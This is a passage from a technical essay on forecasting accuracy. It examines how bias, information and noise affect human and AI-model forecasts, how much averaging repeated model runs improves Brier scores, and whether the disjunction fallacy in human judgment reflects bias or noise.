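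Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2015. They looked mainly at forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. Removing all noise would have lowered the Brier score by roughly 50%. Removing all bias would have lowered it by about 25%, as would supplying all missing information.

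Noise was also the main reason some groups did better than others. A tutorial in probabilistic reasoning lowered the Brier score of people working alone from 0.21 to 0.19. The organisers had designed it largely to reduce biases, such as ignoring base rates, but nearly all the gain came from lower noise. Superforecasters scored 0.08 on questions where untrained individuals scored 0.19, and lower noise accounted for about half that difference. In the model's estimates, superforecasters had 0.28 for noise and 0.60 for information, while untrained individuals had 1.02 for noise and 0.32 for information.

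Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters' success comes more from consistency than from reading the news unusually well. They may be right, but the model treats whatever remains after bias and information as noise, which can include systematic errors that the model omits. When the researchers tested the model on simulated data, it recovered the true values reasonably well, so seriously mistaking such errors for noise is less likely but still possible. The 50% figure doesn't estimate what averaging one forecaster's repeated answers could achieve, because so much of this noise is level noise, pattern noise or overconfidence.

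### Why an average can be too timid without any bias

The coin game also shows how averaging can waste information. Suppose Anna sees only the first toss and Ben sees only the second, and neither has any bias or noise.

| Tosses | Anna | Ben | Mean | Right answer for someone who saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Heads, tails | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
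| Tails, tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anna and Ben are each perfectly calibrated, since two heads come up in half of the games in which Anna answers 0.50, and the same is true of Ben. Their mean is not calibrated, because two heads always come up when it is 0.50 and never when it is 0.25. Averaging still improves the expected Brier score from 0.125 to 0.094, but someone who combined the two observations would score 0.

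This happens whenever calibrated forecasters disagree. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) point out in *Partial Information Framework* that the variance of a calibrated forecast equals its covariance with the outcome. In the coin game, both are 0.0625 for Anna and for Ben. Their mean has the same covariance with the outcome, but its variance is only 0.03125 because averaging removes their disagreement. The mean therefore moves too little. In a straight-line fit, the frequency of two heads rises by 20 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the mean.

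Noise caused the earlier pull towards 50%, but here the average is too close to 50% even without noise. Each forecaster is rightly cautious about what they don't know, and averaging doesn't correct for that caution even though the group knows more than any one of them.

Whether making the average more extreme helps depends on why the forecasters disagree. If Anna and Ben had seen the same toss and differed only because of small random errors, neither would have evidence the other lacked, and making their average more extreme could make it less accurate. Satopää and colleagues argued in 2015 that differences in information often matter more than noise in such polls. In their tests, a method based on information differences beat methods based on measurement error, both on the tournament's probabilities and on students' guesses of people's weights from photographs.

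### What averaging does to a crowd's forecasts

A better score alone doesn't show why a method works, so Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used the BIN model in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2022) to examine several ways of combining the Good Judgment Project's forecasts.

Taking the plain mean of untrained individuals' forecasts reduced noise, which lowered the expected Brier score by 0.07. It also added some bias and lost some information, which together raised the score by 0.02, so the net improvement was about 0.05. Larger crowds, up to 75 people, reduced the noise a little further but did not overcome the bias towards 50%.

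Averaging on the probit scale avoided nearly all of this loss. Like log-odds, this scale stretches out the probabilities near 0 and 1. The probit average improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise and left the individuals' bias and information roughly unchanged. This is good evidence from people for the first half of the claim about AI forecasts, that averaging removes noise and leaves bias. But a crowd contains level and pattern noise, which repeated runs of one model lack, so the gain of 0.05 is a poor guide to how much averaging those runs would improve accuracy.

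Some methods did more than reduce noise. One of them, the regularized Bayesian aggregator, estimates how much of the disagreement comes from noise and how much from different information, then usually moves the average further from 50%. About half of its improvement came from lower noise, and the rest came from lower bias and better use of information. For forecasts made long before the outcome, lower bias contributed more than better use of information. This somewhat weakens the 2015 argument, because a method that makes forecasts more extreme can beat an average by correcting a bias, even if the forecasters know much the same things.

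Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also improved all three components. They made better use of the crowd's scattered information and had a larger overall gain than any of the statistical methods that need no record of past performance.

Where past outcomes were available, Satopää and colleagues also tested recalibration, using a formula that shifts and stretches the probit average. One system combined recalibration with extra weight for recent forecasts and better forecasters. In that system, recalibration produced essentially all of the reduction in bias, while the weighting produced most of the reduction in noise. But recalibration sometimes added noise to long-range forecasts, probably because the formula had fitted chance patterns in the past data.

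For the superforecasters' forecasts, the differences in performance between the plain average and the other methods that need no past data were small and not statistically significant. Satopää and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters already shared most of the useful public information, and that their remaining disagreement was therefore mostly noise.

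## How much repeated runs of one model gain from averaging

Researchers have scored one model's forecasts on the same questions twice, once with a single run and once with an average of several. These comparisons show the effect of averaging repeated runs more directly than evidence from human crowds does.

### Ten runs of the AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster runs a language model, by default OpenAI's o3, ten times on each question. Each run chooses its own searches and produces a probability without access to the other runs. The full system then uses a further run to investigate disagreements among the ten and recalibrates the result, but Alur and colleagues also scored the plain average. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, one randomly chosen run per question had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the mean of all ten runs had a score of 0.1140.

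Averaging improved the score by 0.0042, or 3.6%. That is more than a third of the gap between o3 without the rest of the system (0.1221) and superforecasters (0.1110). Good search helped about twice as much, since the system scored 0.0090 worse with no search (0.1230) than with its best search method.

The 1/N rule gives an estimate of how much further runs could help. If the runs are independent given the question, averaging ten of them removes nine tenths of the noise. This lowers the score by 0.0042, so removing all of the noise would lower it by 0.0042/0.9, or about 0.0047. The average of a very large number of runs would then score 0.1182 − 0.0047 = 0.1135, which is within 0.0005 of the score for ten runs. A noise term of 0.0047 corresponds to a standard deviation of about seven percentage points.

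The limit is more certain than the amount of noise. In another comparison on the same questions, Alur and colleagues report a different score without aggregation, 0.1199, probably because they drew a different random run for each question. With that score, the same calculation gives 40% more noise (0.0066), but the limit barely changes (0.1133) because it depends mainly on the ten-run average.

The ten-run score of 0.1135 includes the outcome uncertainty, which may well be the largest part, so it should not all be treated as bias. It would also include any noise that all ten runs share, although separate searches make shared noise less likely. Some of the score is correctable error, since a fixed recalibration formula lowered it to 0.1076. Some of that error may come from averaging rather than from the model, because averaging can pull forecasts towards 50%.

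To find out how many runs are worth averaging, Alur and colleagues used a harder set of 1,610 prediction-market questions. They collected 50 forecasts for each question and drew random groups of different sizes. The score improved sharply from one forecast to five and only a little more from five to fifteen. This matches the 1/N rule, under which five runs remove 80% of the noise and fifteen remove 93%.

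The experiment's result was almost guaranteed, however, because random draws from a fixed pool are independent by construction. Any noise common to all 50 forecasts would therefore look like bias. The result is a good guide to how many runs to average, but it doesn't test whether the runs are independent.

It also shows that a single run can be an unreliable measure of a model. Even over 1,610 questions, the score from one run per question varied considerably by chance. Two models whose benchmark scores differ by a few thousandths may therefore switch ranks in a repeat test.

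Averaging helped another system more, because its forecasts were noisier than the AIA Forecaster's. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with the search engine Perplexity lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417, or by 6.6%. By the same calculation, the limit is 0.1406 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.105. The two systems' limits aren't comparable, because the questions were different.

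### Questions on which every run is wrong

A small average gain can hide large errors that all runs share. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, looked for such errors with Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), a benchmark of 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025. It includes a stored collection of about 15 million web documents from before the questions were asked. A forecasting agent (a model that can search and read pages by itself) can research the same question in this collection repeatedly, so differences between its runs come from the agent and not from changes on the web.

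The researchers ran an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. They chose these questions because another model had scored badly on them and its forecasts had varied between runs.

| Runs on the correct side of 50% | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 45% |
| 1 to 3 | 36 | 18% |
| 4 | 5 | 3% |
| 5 to 7 | 34 | 17% |
| All 8 | 36 | 18% |

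The standard deviation of the answers to a question averaged 0.08, so averaging eight runs would lower the Brier score by roughly 0.0056. On the 89 questions in the top row, the mean of the eight answers is also on the wrong side of 50%, so its squared error is more than 0.25. Those questions alone add more than 0.11 to the average score on the whole set, about twenty times the reduction from averaging.

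Not all of this is bias. Liptay and colleagues could not tell which of three possible explanations applied: the stored pages lacked crucial information, the question was too hard for the agent, or the outcome really was unlikely. If the right probability of an event is 20%, every run should forecast 20%, and every run will then be on the wrong side of 50% in the one case in five where the event happens.

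The way the researchers chose the questions made such cases more common. Suppose there are 100 questions, each about an event with a 20% chance of happening, and a perfect forecaster answers 20% every time. About 20 of the events will happen, and the forecaster will score worst on those questions. Anyone who selects the worst-scoring questions will therefore get the ones where the perfect forecaster looks wrong. The researchers used a different model's scores to select questions, but when an unlikely event happens, two good models will usually both score badly. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the agent is biased.

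### Mistakes that recur

The agent's reasoning is better evidence of shared error. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 questions on which the agent had either scored worst or done much worse than a stronger system built by the same researchers. The comparison with the stronger system guards against hindsight, because a good forecast was evidently possible before the outcome was known. The experts judged most of the 130 forecasts to be high quality but found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. To check that an error was not an accident, the researchers reran the agent and kept only cases where both runs made the same mistake.

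One question was whether ASUU, a Nigerian union of university staff, would start a new nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. The union was already holding a two-week warning strike, which had begun too early to count. Its president had threatened that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". The agent's two runs gave 72% and 75%. The agent had read that the union would meet again before deciding what to do next, but its final reasoning left this out. The stronger system gave 30%, citing progress in the negotiations and the union's habit of allowing the government a few weeks after suspending a warning strike. No qualifying strike took place.

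Another question was whether the lower house of Brazil's parliament would pass a long-delayed environmental bill by the end of the year. The agent gave 30% and 35%, and the stronger system gave 70%. The house passed the bill on 29 October, shortly before Brazil hosted COP30, the United Nations climate summit, where the government wanted an achievement to present. In its first run, the agent made 17 searches about the bill's number and progress and none about the summit.

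The second run happened to find the connection through a broader search. *Run agents twice for fun and profit*, a blog post by FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, uses this to illustrate the value of a second run. But the new information raised the forecast by only five percentage points, because the agent still gave more weight to the bill's history of delays. Averaging the two forecasts gives a squared error of 0.456, just 0.0006 below the average of their separate errors. The stronger system's forecast scored 0.09. Most of the error came from the weight both runs gave to past delays, so averaging did not remove it.

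Other mistakes among the 24 included relying on a base rate after the process behind it had been disrupted, and reaching a good forecast but then retreating to a more cautious one. Because the researchers discarded errors that didn't recur, we can't use these cases to estimate what proportion of errors the runs share. A mistake that appears in both runs also may not be permanent, since one that occurs in half of all runs will appear in both a quarter of the time.

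The blog post also reports that two Opus 4.6 runs each scored 0.130 on 1,367 of the BTF-2 questions, while the mean of those runs and one each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 0.125. That improvement combines the effects of repeating runs and mixing models. Neither the post nor the paper gives a score for the mean of the two Opus runs alone. If their noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 on every question, that mean would score about 0.127. The true figure is probably a little worse, because the 0.08 comes from questions chosen partly for disagreement between runs.

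The post's advice to run an agent twice is still reasonable. Each run costs about $0.55 per question, and under the 1/N rule a second run removes half of the noise. The next eight runs together remove only another 40% of the original noise.

### Thirty answers to a Fermi problem

The error that runs share is easier to measure when researchers know the right answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from 15 models that anyone can download, usually about 350 answers from each model to each problem. They measured errors and averaged answers on a power-of-ten scale, where an answer ten times too high has an error of +1.

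For a given question, the deviations of two runs of the same model had a correlation between −0.01 and +0.03, depending on the model. But for some models, different batches of runs had used different versions of the prompt. When Fortuna and Bertalanič measured deviations from a question's mean over all batches, runs in the same batch had correlations of up to 0.65. A shared prompt can therefore cause the same kind of dependence as a shared search.

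Averaging reduced error very little, even though the noise was almost independent, because question-level error made up 90.6% of the error variance in the median model. Thirty runs were equivalent to only 1.10 independent ones. Averaging them reduced the average size of the error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the errors had been just as large but randomly positive or negative on each question, averaging thirty runs would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

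Averaging reduced the error by only 1.7%, although noise made up about 9% of the variance, because Fortuna and Bertalanič measured absolute rather than squared error. As with Herzog and Hertwig's historical dates, averaging reduces absolute error only when some answers are too high and others too low. If all thirty answers are far too high, it makes almost no difference how much they vary.

All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the turning point at around a million. This resembles the way forecasting models hedge towards 50%. But this tendency explained only 17% of the question-level error in the median model, so most of the shared error was more specific to individual problems. Removing 29 suspicious problems changed the average question-level error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key weren't the main cause either.

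Letting copies of one model discuss their answers made them agree more without making them much more accurate. In teams of five, each copy saw the others' answers and revised its own twice. Disagreement fell by 93%, but the variance of the question-level error fell by a median of only 0.9%. The whole procedure, including the averaging, reduced the error by 2.1%. In a separate test, copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' improved at least as much. Agreement after discussion is therefore an even weaker sign of accuracy than agreement between separate runs.

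Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried to correct the answers with a straight-line formula fitted to other problems. This removed the overall bias but left the question-level deviations almost unchanged, as expected, since the formula used no information specific to each problem. In another test, on a mixed group of models, they had a calculator multiply the numbers in each estimate. The answers got worse because the main source of error was the choice of numbers, not the arithmetic.

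The figure of 0.906 probably doesn't apply to modern forecasting systems. It comes from fairly small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading systems use much stronger ones. The tested models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, a limit on answer length and no search. Their temperature was set to 0.4, which keeps the noise fairly low.

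The gain from averaging also depends on the task. The answers here ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and single runs were wrong by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63% of the problems, depending on the model. Errors of that size are much larger than the noise, but a probability can't be off by more than 1. The near-independence of the runs is more likely to carry over to forecasting, as long as the runs don't share a search, because it comes from how the software draws each answer.

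### Where averaging helps a great deal

Fortuna and Bertalanič found one much larger gain. On 15 questions about everyday objects, 30 runs reduced one model's error by 21.7%, although the median gain was still only 2.1%. The questions come from *Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025), which asked ten models how many marbles, sweets or coins would fill various containers, drew 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, and took the median.

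The model Mixtral 8x7B gave 30 different answers, from 0 to 73,384, when asked how many marbles fill a measuring cup. The highest came from a wildly wrong figure for the cup's volume. The median was 81, and the true number was 62.

Combining repeated answers made weak models much more accurate over all 15 questions. Llama 2 70B's average error was 29 times the true value when it answered once at a temperature of zero, but the median of its 30 answers had an average error of 0.49 times the true value. GPT-4, a stronger model, improved only from 1.04 to 1.00 times the true value.

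Relative error exaggerates these gains, because a single answer that is far too high can dominate the average. An answer of 73,384 marbles has a relative error of nearly 1,200, but an error of only about 3 when measured in powers of ten. The pattern still fits the formula, because a weak model makes large mistakes that change from run to run, and the median removes many of them. A stronger model makes fewer such mistakes, so more of its remaining error is shared across runs.

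Other errors survived aggregation even in weak models. Chuang and colleagues gave models the results of earlier elections and asked for Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each US state in 2024. Llama 2 7B's median answers implied 194 electoral votes for Donald Trump, who won 312. Taking the median was the most accurate of the four methods they compared, and a single answer per state at a temperature of zero implied only 176. The median forecast still leaned clearly towards the Democrats, and the researchers could not explain why.

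### Bias, information and noise in model forecasts

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* applies the BIN model, which Satopää and colleagues developed for human forecasters, to repeated runs. The researchers trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, a freely available OpenAI model, on 7,076 questions with known outcomes, using a different proper scoring rule to reward each version. The original and the five trained versions then answered each of 965 new questions five times at a temperature of 1. The prompt for each question contained the same news summaries every time, so the runs could differ only in their reasoning.

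| Model | Average Brier score of the five runs | Brier score of the median answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1861 | 0.1788 | 0.0073 |
| Trained on the log score | 0.1653 | 0.1627 | 0.0026 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | 0.0038 |

The other three versions gained 0.0030 to 0.0032. The original model benefited most from combining its runs, but its combined forecast was still worse than an average single run of any trained version. Training on the Brier score improved a typical run by 0.0213, almost three times as much as the original gained from combining five runs.

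According to the BIN analysis of all five runs, training improved the forecasts mainly by reducing bias. Lower bias reduced the original model's estimated Brier score by 3.7% to 6.6%, and better information reduced it by 1.3% to 3.7%. The effect of changes in noise ranged from a 2.6% improvement to a 1.6% deterioration. By contrast, when people in the Good Judgment Project were trained in probabilistic reasoning, nearly all of their improvement came from lower noise.

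The original model probably gave events too high a probability on average. Only 28.5% of the events happened, and the trained versions gave low probabilities much more often. Averaging more runs would not have corrected this bias.

As with human forecasters, noise in the BIN model can include mistakes that recur in every run, and there is some sign of that here. The noise advantage of the version trained on the log score was 2.6% when the analysis used all the runs and 1.3% when it used the median answers. If all the noise had been normally distributed variation between independent runs, taking the median of five would have removed about 70% of its variance, and the advantage should have shrunk further. These estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter.

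### Does more noise give a better average?

Noise can't improve an average by itself, but a change that makes runs more varied may also bring their mean closer to the right probability. With enough runs, this can outweigh the extra noise. Suppose one set-up has a squared bias of 0.0100 and a noise variance of 0.0020, while a more exploratory one has 0.0080 for each. If the noise is independent between runs, the exploratory set-up has a higher expected squared error for a single run (0.0160 against 0.0120) but a lower one for an average of four or more.

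| Independent runs averaged | Excess error, steady set-up | Excess error, exploratory set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0120 | 0.0160 |
| 3 | 0.0107 | 0.0107 |
| 10 | 0.0102 | 0.0088 |

The steady set-up is better for a single forecast, but the exploratory one is better for an average of more than three forecasts. A benchmark that scores only single runs would therefore rank the steady set-up higher, even though it is the worse choice for a system that averages ten runs.

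Two of the GPT-OSS versions may be a real example. In the BIN analysis, the version trained on the Brier score had better information but more noise than the one trained on the log score. Their accuracy differed by only 0.0005 on single runs, but by 0.0017 when their median answers were compared. When the researchers repeated the training three times, the contrast in information and noise remained, but the version trained on the log score had the slightly better average, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

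Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make runs more varied, but it seems to do little to improve their average. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models, the spread of the answers became more than four times as wide, but the error of ten-run averages changed by at most about 1%. The variance of the question-level error fell by 3% to 4%, while the noise variance rose by a similar amount.

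*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee et al., 2026) had three models estimate the weights of people and objects from photographs. Each model answered 15 times at each of five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. Taking the median of those 75 answers was not significantly better than using a temperature of zero. But the models had to reply with just a number, so repeated runs could not follow different lines of reasoning.

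Chuang and colleagues let their models reason step by step, which may be why they found such large gains over a temperature of zero. A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but not more accurate. If the model's most probable line of reasoning contains an arithmetic error, the model will repeat it in nearly every run at a low temperature, so an error that would have varied between runs becomes a bias. A higher temperature lets some runs avoid the error.

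Varying the search could help more than varying the temperature, because a different search can add evidence. On BTF-2, Opus 4.6 scored better when it did its own research (0.131) than when it received summaries prepared by another system (0.153), while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with the summaries. The Opus result shows that the research matters, but it doesn't test the effect of varying the search, because the summaries may have been worse for this purpose. A proper test would use the same model and questions, and compare an average of runs that search separately with an average of runs that share one search.

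Having each run do its own web search doesn't obviously make the forecasts much noisier. Results for the AIA Forecaster and GPT-5.1, which both searched the web, imply a standard deviation between runs of roughly 0.07 to 0.105. For the GPT-OSS versions in the table, which were given fixed news summaries, the gains from taking the median imply about 0.06 to 0.10 if the noise is bell-shaped. These ranges overlap, but the models and questions were too different for a close comparison.

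Some variation between runs contains no evidence. Murphy points out that a run may fail, for example because the network connection times out. If the system counts a failed run as 50%, one failure in five lowers an average of 95% to 86%. Averaging in log-odds reduces the drop to about four percentage points. But if a fifth of all runs fail, adding more runs won't help, because the failures will keep pulling the average toward 50%. Leaving failed runs out or repeating them is better.

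## The disjunction fallacy in people, as bias or as noise

Averaging leaves the disjunction fallacy in place only if a forecaster's mean answers show it, and not just some of the single answers. Psychologists have debated much the same question about people. Some think people judge "A or B" by a method that gives the wrong answer on average. Others think the method is sound but memory is noisy, in which case averaging could remove the fallacy.

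### How often people break the rule

Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, asked 105 people to rank events by probability. In one problem, the events were that American car companies would raise their average prices by at least $25, that the Detroit Tigers would finish the baseball season with a better record than the Cleveland Indians, that both would happen, and that at least one would happen (the disjunction). On each problem, more than half the participants ranked the disjunction below at least one of its parts.

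The error rates in this study were 55% to 73%, which is about what guessing would produce. Someone who ranked the disjunction and its two parts at random would put the disjunction on top a third of the time, and so would make an error in 67% of cases.

A second study, with 174 students, is more informative. The error rate was over 80%, and students most often ranked the disjunction as more likely than one of its parts but less likely than the other. In everyday speech, "A or B" can mean "one or the other, but not both", which can be less likely than A alone. To check whether this misreading explained the errors, Carlson and Yates gave some students the wording "A or B, or both", but it made no detectable difference.

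Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993), in *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It*, gave participants a short description of a case and asked them to rank seven categories, some of which contained others, as South America contains Brazil. Some participants ranked the categories by probability and others by how willing they were to bet on them. Ranking Brazil above South America is a mistake under either instruction. Other participants ranked the categories by how inclined they were to predict them or by how well they suited the case, where the same ranking is not a mistake because "Brazil" is a more informative prediction and may suit the description better. Participants ranked the narrower category above the broader one equally often under all four instructions, which suggests that they judged how well each category fitted the description even when asked about probability.

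Rankings don't show how large the errors are. For *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (2024), Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues collected numerical judgments shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. Each participant used a slider to give 78 probabilities that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states or combinations of states. The 1,162 people in the analysis rated 53% of the disjunctions as less likely than at least one of their parts. People who did well on a short test of careful reasoning made fewer of these errors but still made some.

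Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, reanalysed the answers of 553 of these people and found a disjunction fallacy rate of 57.5%, compared with 18.7% for GPT-5 on the same task. In about two fifths of the human errors, people judged the disjunction less likely than each of its parts.

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, found similar rates for a more familiar topic, the weather in Ireland. For example, they asked how likely a randomly chosen day was to be cloudy, cold, or "cloudy or cold".

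| Experiment | People analysed | Task | Disjunctions below at least one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Yates, first study | 101 | Ranking future events | 55–73%, depending on the problem |
| Carlson and Yates, second study | 174 | Ranking future events | 74–89%, depending on the problem |
| Costello and Watts, first experiment | 83 | Rating weather | 51% |
| Costello and Watts, second experiment | 66 | Rating weather | 40% |
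| Huang and colleagues | 1,162 | Rating election results | 53% |

The rates are lower for ratings, perhaps partly because a rating allows ties. Someone who thinks "A or B" and A are equally likely can give both the same number without error, but must put one first in a ranking.

### Two errors that are easy to confuse with it

People tend to underestimate the probability of events that can happen in many ways. If a machine has ten parts and each has an independent 5% chance of failing this year, the chance that at least one will fail is about 40%. An answer of 15% is far too low, but it does not commit the disjunction fallacy, because it is higher than the 5% chance that any one part will fail.

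People also often give the parts of an event probabilities that add up to more than the probability they give the whole. Suppose someone gives three mutually exclusive ways a company could fail probabilities of 25%, 20% and 15%, but gives failure as a whole only 40%. These judgments are incoherent, because the parts add up to 60%. But the disjunction fallacy requires judging the whole less likely than one of its parts, which here would mean putting failure as a whole below 25%.

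Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, is the best-known explanation of these excessive totals. On this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and a description gets more support when it brings more possibilities to mind. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

People judge "homicide" less likely than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Asking about the parts separately can therefore raise the overall estimate, which may help when it is too low.

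The formula implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its only alternative add up to 100%. Many experiments have confirmed this, but in the election study 72% of such pairs added up to more than 100%. The excess was much larger for the four possible combinations of results in two states. According to Imannezhad and colleagues, those totals differed from 100% by an average of 125 percentage points.

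Support theory in its original form does not explain the disjunction fallacy. In that theory, when a description names two mutually exclusive possibilities, their supports add up, so the disjunction should have at least as much support as either possibility. *Similarity between hypotheses and evidence* reports that when people judge by similarity, certain disjunctions get less support than one of their parts.

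### Accounts on which the error is systematic

The older explanation, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, is that people often judge probability by similarity, or how well a case represents a category. Their most famous example describes Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is the conjunction fallacy. The same habit can produce the disjunction fallacy. People may think Linda is less likely to be "a feminist or a bank teller" than a feminist, because "bank teller" doesn't fit her.

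Carlson and Yates proposed that people instead average the probabilities of the parts. Suppose someone's bus is late on 80% of days and it rains on 20%, independently of each other. The probability of at least one is 0.80 + 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.84. Someone who averages the two, giving the late bus 70% of the weight and rain 30%, would answer 0.62. An average of two different numbers is always below the higher one, so on this account people should normally commit the fallacy whenever the two probabilities differ.

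Averaging explains why the students in the second study usually ranked the disjunction between its parts. But it can't explain why 11% to 41% of them ranked it below both, depending on the problem. Carlson and Yates conclude that people use several methods and that the same person may switch between them.

In a later version of this account, Håkan Nilsson, Peter Juslin and colleagues added noise to the average. The noise sometimes hides the mistake, as in the earlier example of incoherent means, so averaging many judgments would make the fallacy more frequent.

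### Noise in memory as an explanation

Costello and Watts assume that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases and make random mistakes as they count. Suppose the person with the late bus remembers 100 days. The bus was late on 80 of them, and on 84 it was late or it rained. For each day, the person has a small probability d of misreading whether the event happened.

If d is 0.1, the person will on average overlook 8 of the 80 late days and wrongly count 2 of the other 20. The expected count is 74, so the mean judgment is 0.74 instead of 0.80. For an event with probability P,

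mean judgment = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

The mistakes don't cancel, because people can overlook more cases of a common event than they can add by mistake. The reverse is true for a rare event, so all mean judgments move towards 50%.

If d is the same for both questions, subtracting one mean judgment from the other gives

mean judgment of "A or B" − mean judgment of A = (1 − 2d) × (P(A or B) − P(A))

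As long as d is below 0.5, this difference can't be negative, so the mean judgments obey the disjunction rule even though each is biased.

Single judgments have a variance of d(1 − d)/m around these means, where m is the number of remembered cases, so they can break the rule by chance. This is most likely when B adds almost nothing to A. The two means are then nearly equal, so either judgment is about equally likely to be higher. A single judgment of "A or B" should therefore fall below the judgment of A at most half the time.

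The 50% limit applies to a comparison with one part, but the experiments usually count an error if the disjunction falls below either part. If all three means are equal, the disjunction comes out highest only a third of the time, so the limit rises to two thirds. The 53% in the election study is therefore compatible with the noise account. The rates in Carlson and Yates's second study exceed even the higher limit. Costello and Watts argue that design flaws produced the rates above 80% in some famous experiments on the conjunction fallacy, and that better-controlled experiments give about 50% or less. Design flaws may also have raised the rates in these rankings, but nobody can tell from the rates alone.

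### What happens when we average the judgments

Suppose each judgment about the bus has a standard deviation of 0.08, as in the earlier examples. In this model, that corresponds to about 14 remembered days. With d = 0.1 for both questions, the mean judgments are 0.74 for the late bus and 0.772 for "late or rain". The gap is 0.032, while the difference between two single judgments has a standard deviation of 0.113 (0.08 times the square root of 2). If the noise is bell-shaped, a single pair of judgments breaks the rule 39% of the time. Averaging ten judgments of each event lowers this to 19%.

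Costello and Watts admit that an equal d for every kind of event is somewhat unrealistic. A disjunction may be harder to check, so suppose that d is 0.2 for "late or rain" and still 0.1 for the late bus. The mean judgment of the disjunction is then 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.2 = 0.704, which is below 0.74. Averaging now makes a violation more likely, as it does if people average the parts and get 0.62. (In the last column, the mean judgment of the late bus is 0.80, and the standard deviation is 0.08 throughout.)

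| Judgments averaged | Violations if d is 0.1 for both | Violations if d is 0.2 for the disjunction | Violations if people average the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 62% | 94% |
| 10 | 19% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

So an account based entirely on random mistakes can still imply that averaging makes the fallacy worse, if people make mistakes at different rates on the two questions.

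Even when averaging removes the fallacy, it leaves the bias. In the first column of percentages, averaging a hundred judgments almost always gives a coherent pair, but the averages are close to 0.74 and 0.772 when the right answers are 0.80 and 0.84. This is because the random mistakes happen while the person is counting, before there is a probability to average, and they move the expected answer towards 50%.

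The Bayesian sampler, which Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2020, leads to the same mean judgments without any misreading. As Huang and colleagues describe it, a person recalls N cases, finds S in which the event happened, and reports

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

This is like adding β imaginary cases in which the event happened and β in which it did not. This is sensible with a small sample, because someone who recalls three late buses out of three should not conclude that the bus is always late. The mean judgment is again (1 − 2d)P + d, with d equal to β/(N + 2β). If β is 1, recalling eight cases gives a d of 0.1 and recalling three gives 0.2. Zhu and colleagues assume that people recall fewer cases for conjunctions and disjunctions because these take more effort. The Bayesian sampler then has a larger d for them, so its mean judgments can break the rule.

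On this account, combining the answers gives a different result from combining the cases behind them. Ten judgments of the late bus, each based on eight cases, average 0.74 because each includes the same precaution. One judgment based on all 80 cases would be 0.79 on average.

### Sums in which the noise should cancel

Costello and Watts's main evidence is a combination of judgments in which the effect of d disappears:

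judgment of A + judgment of B − judgment of "A and B" − judgment of "A or B"

Probability theory requires this sum to be zero. If people count cases with the same d, the sum should also average zero across their estimates, however often they commit the fallacy. In the first weather experiment, it averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, although people committed the fallacy on 51% of the disjunctions.

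The second experiment was less clear. The average there was −3.90, with a standard error of about 1.1 if we treat all 594 values as independent. Costello and Watts combined it with another sum that should be zero, which averaged +3.82, and reported an overall average of −0.01. The overall average is close to zero because the two deviations are in opposite directions and nearly cancel.

They also tested sums that should equal d or 2d. Four sums that should equal d averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points, and two that should equal 2d averaged 48.7 and 52.7. This pattern is harder to dismiss, and it implies a d of about 0.25. People with a higher estimated d also committed the disjunction fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.43), but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Several of the sums subtract the judgment of "A or B", so a low judgment of "A or B" both raises the estimate of d and causes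 the fallacy.

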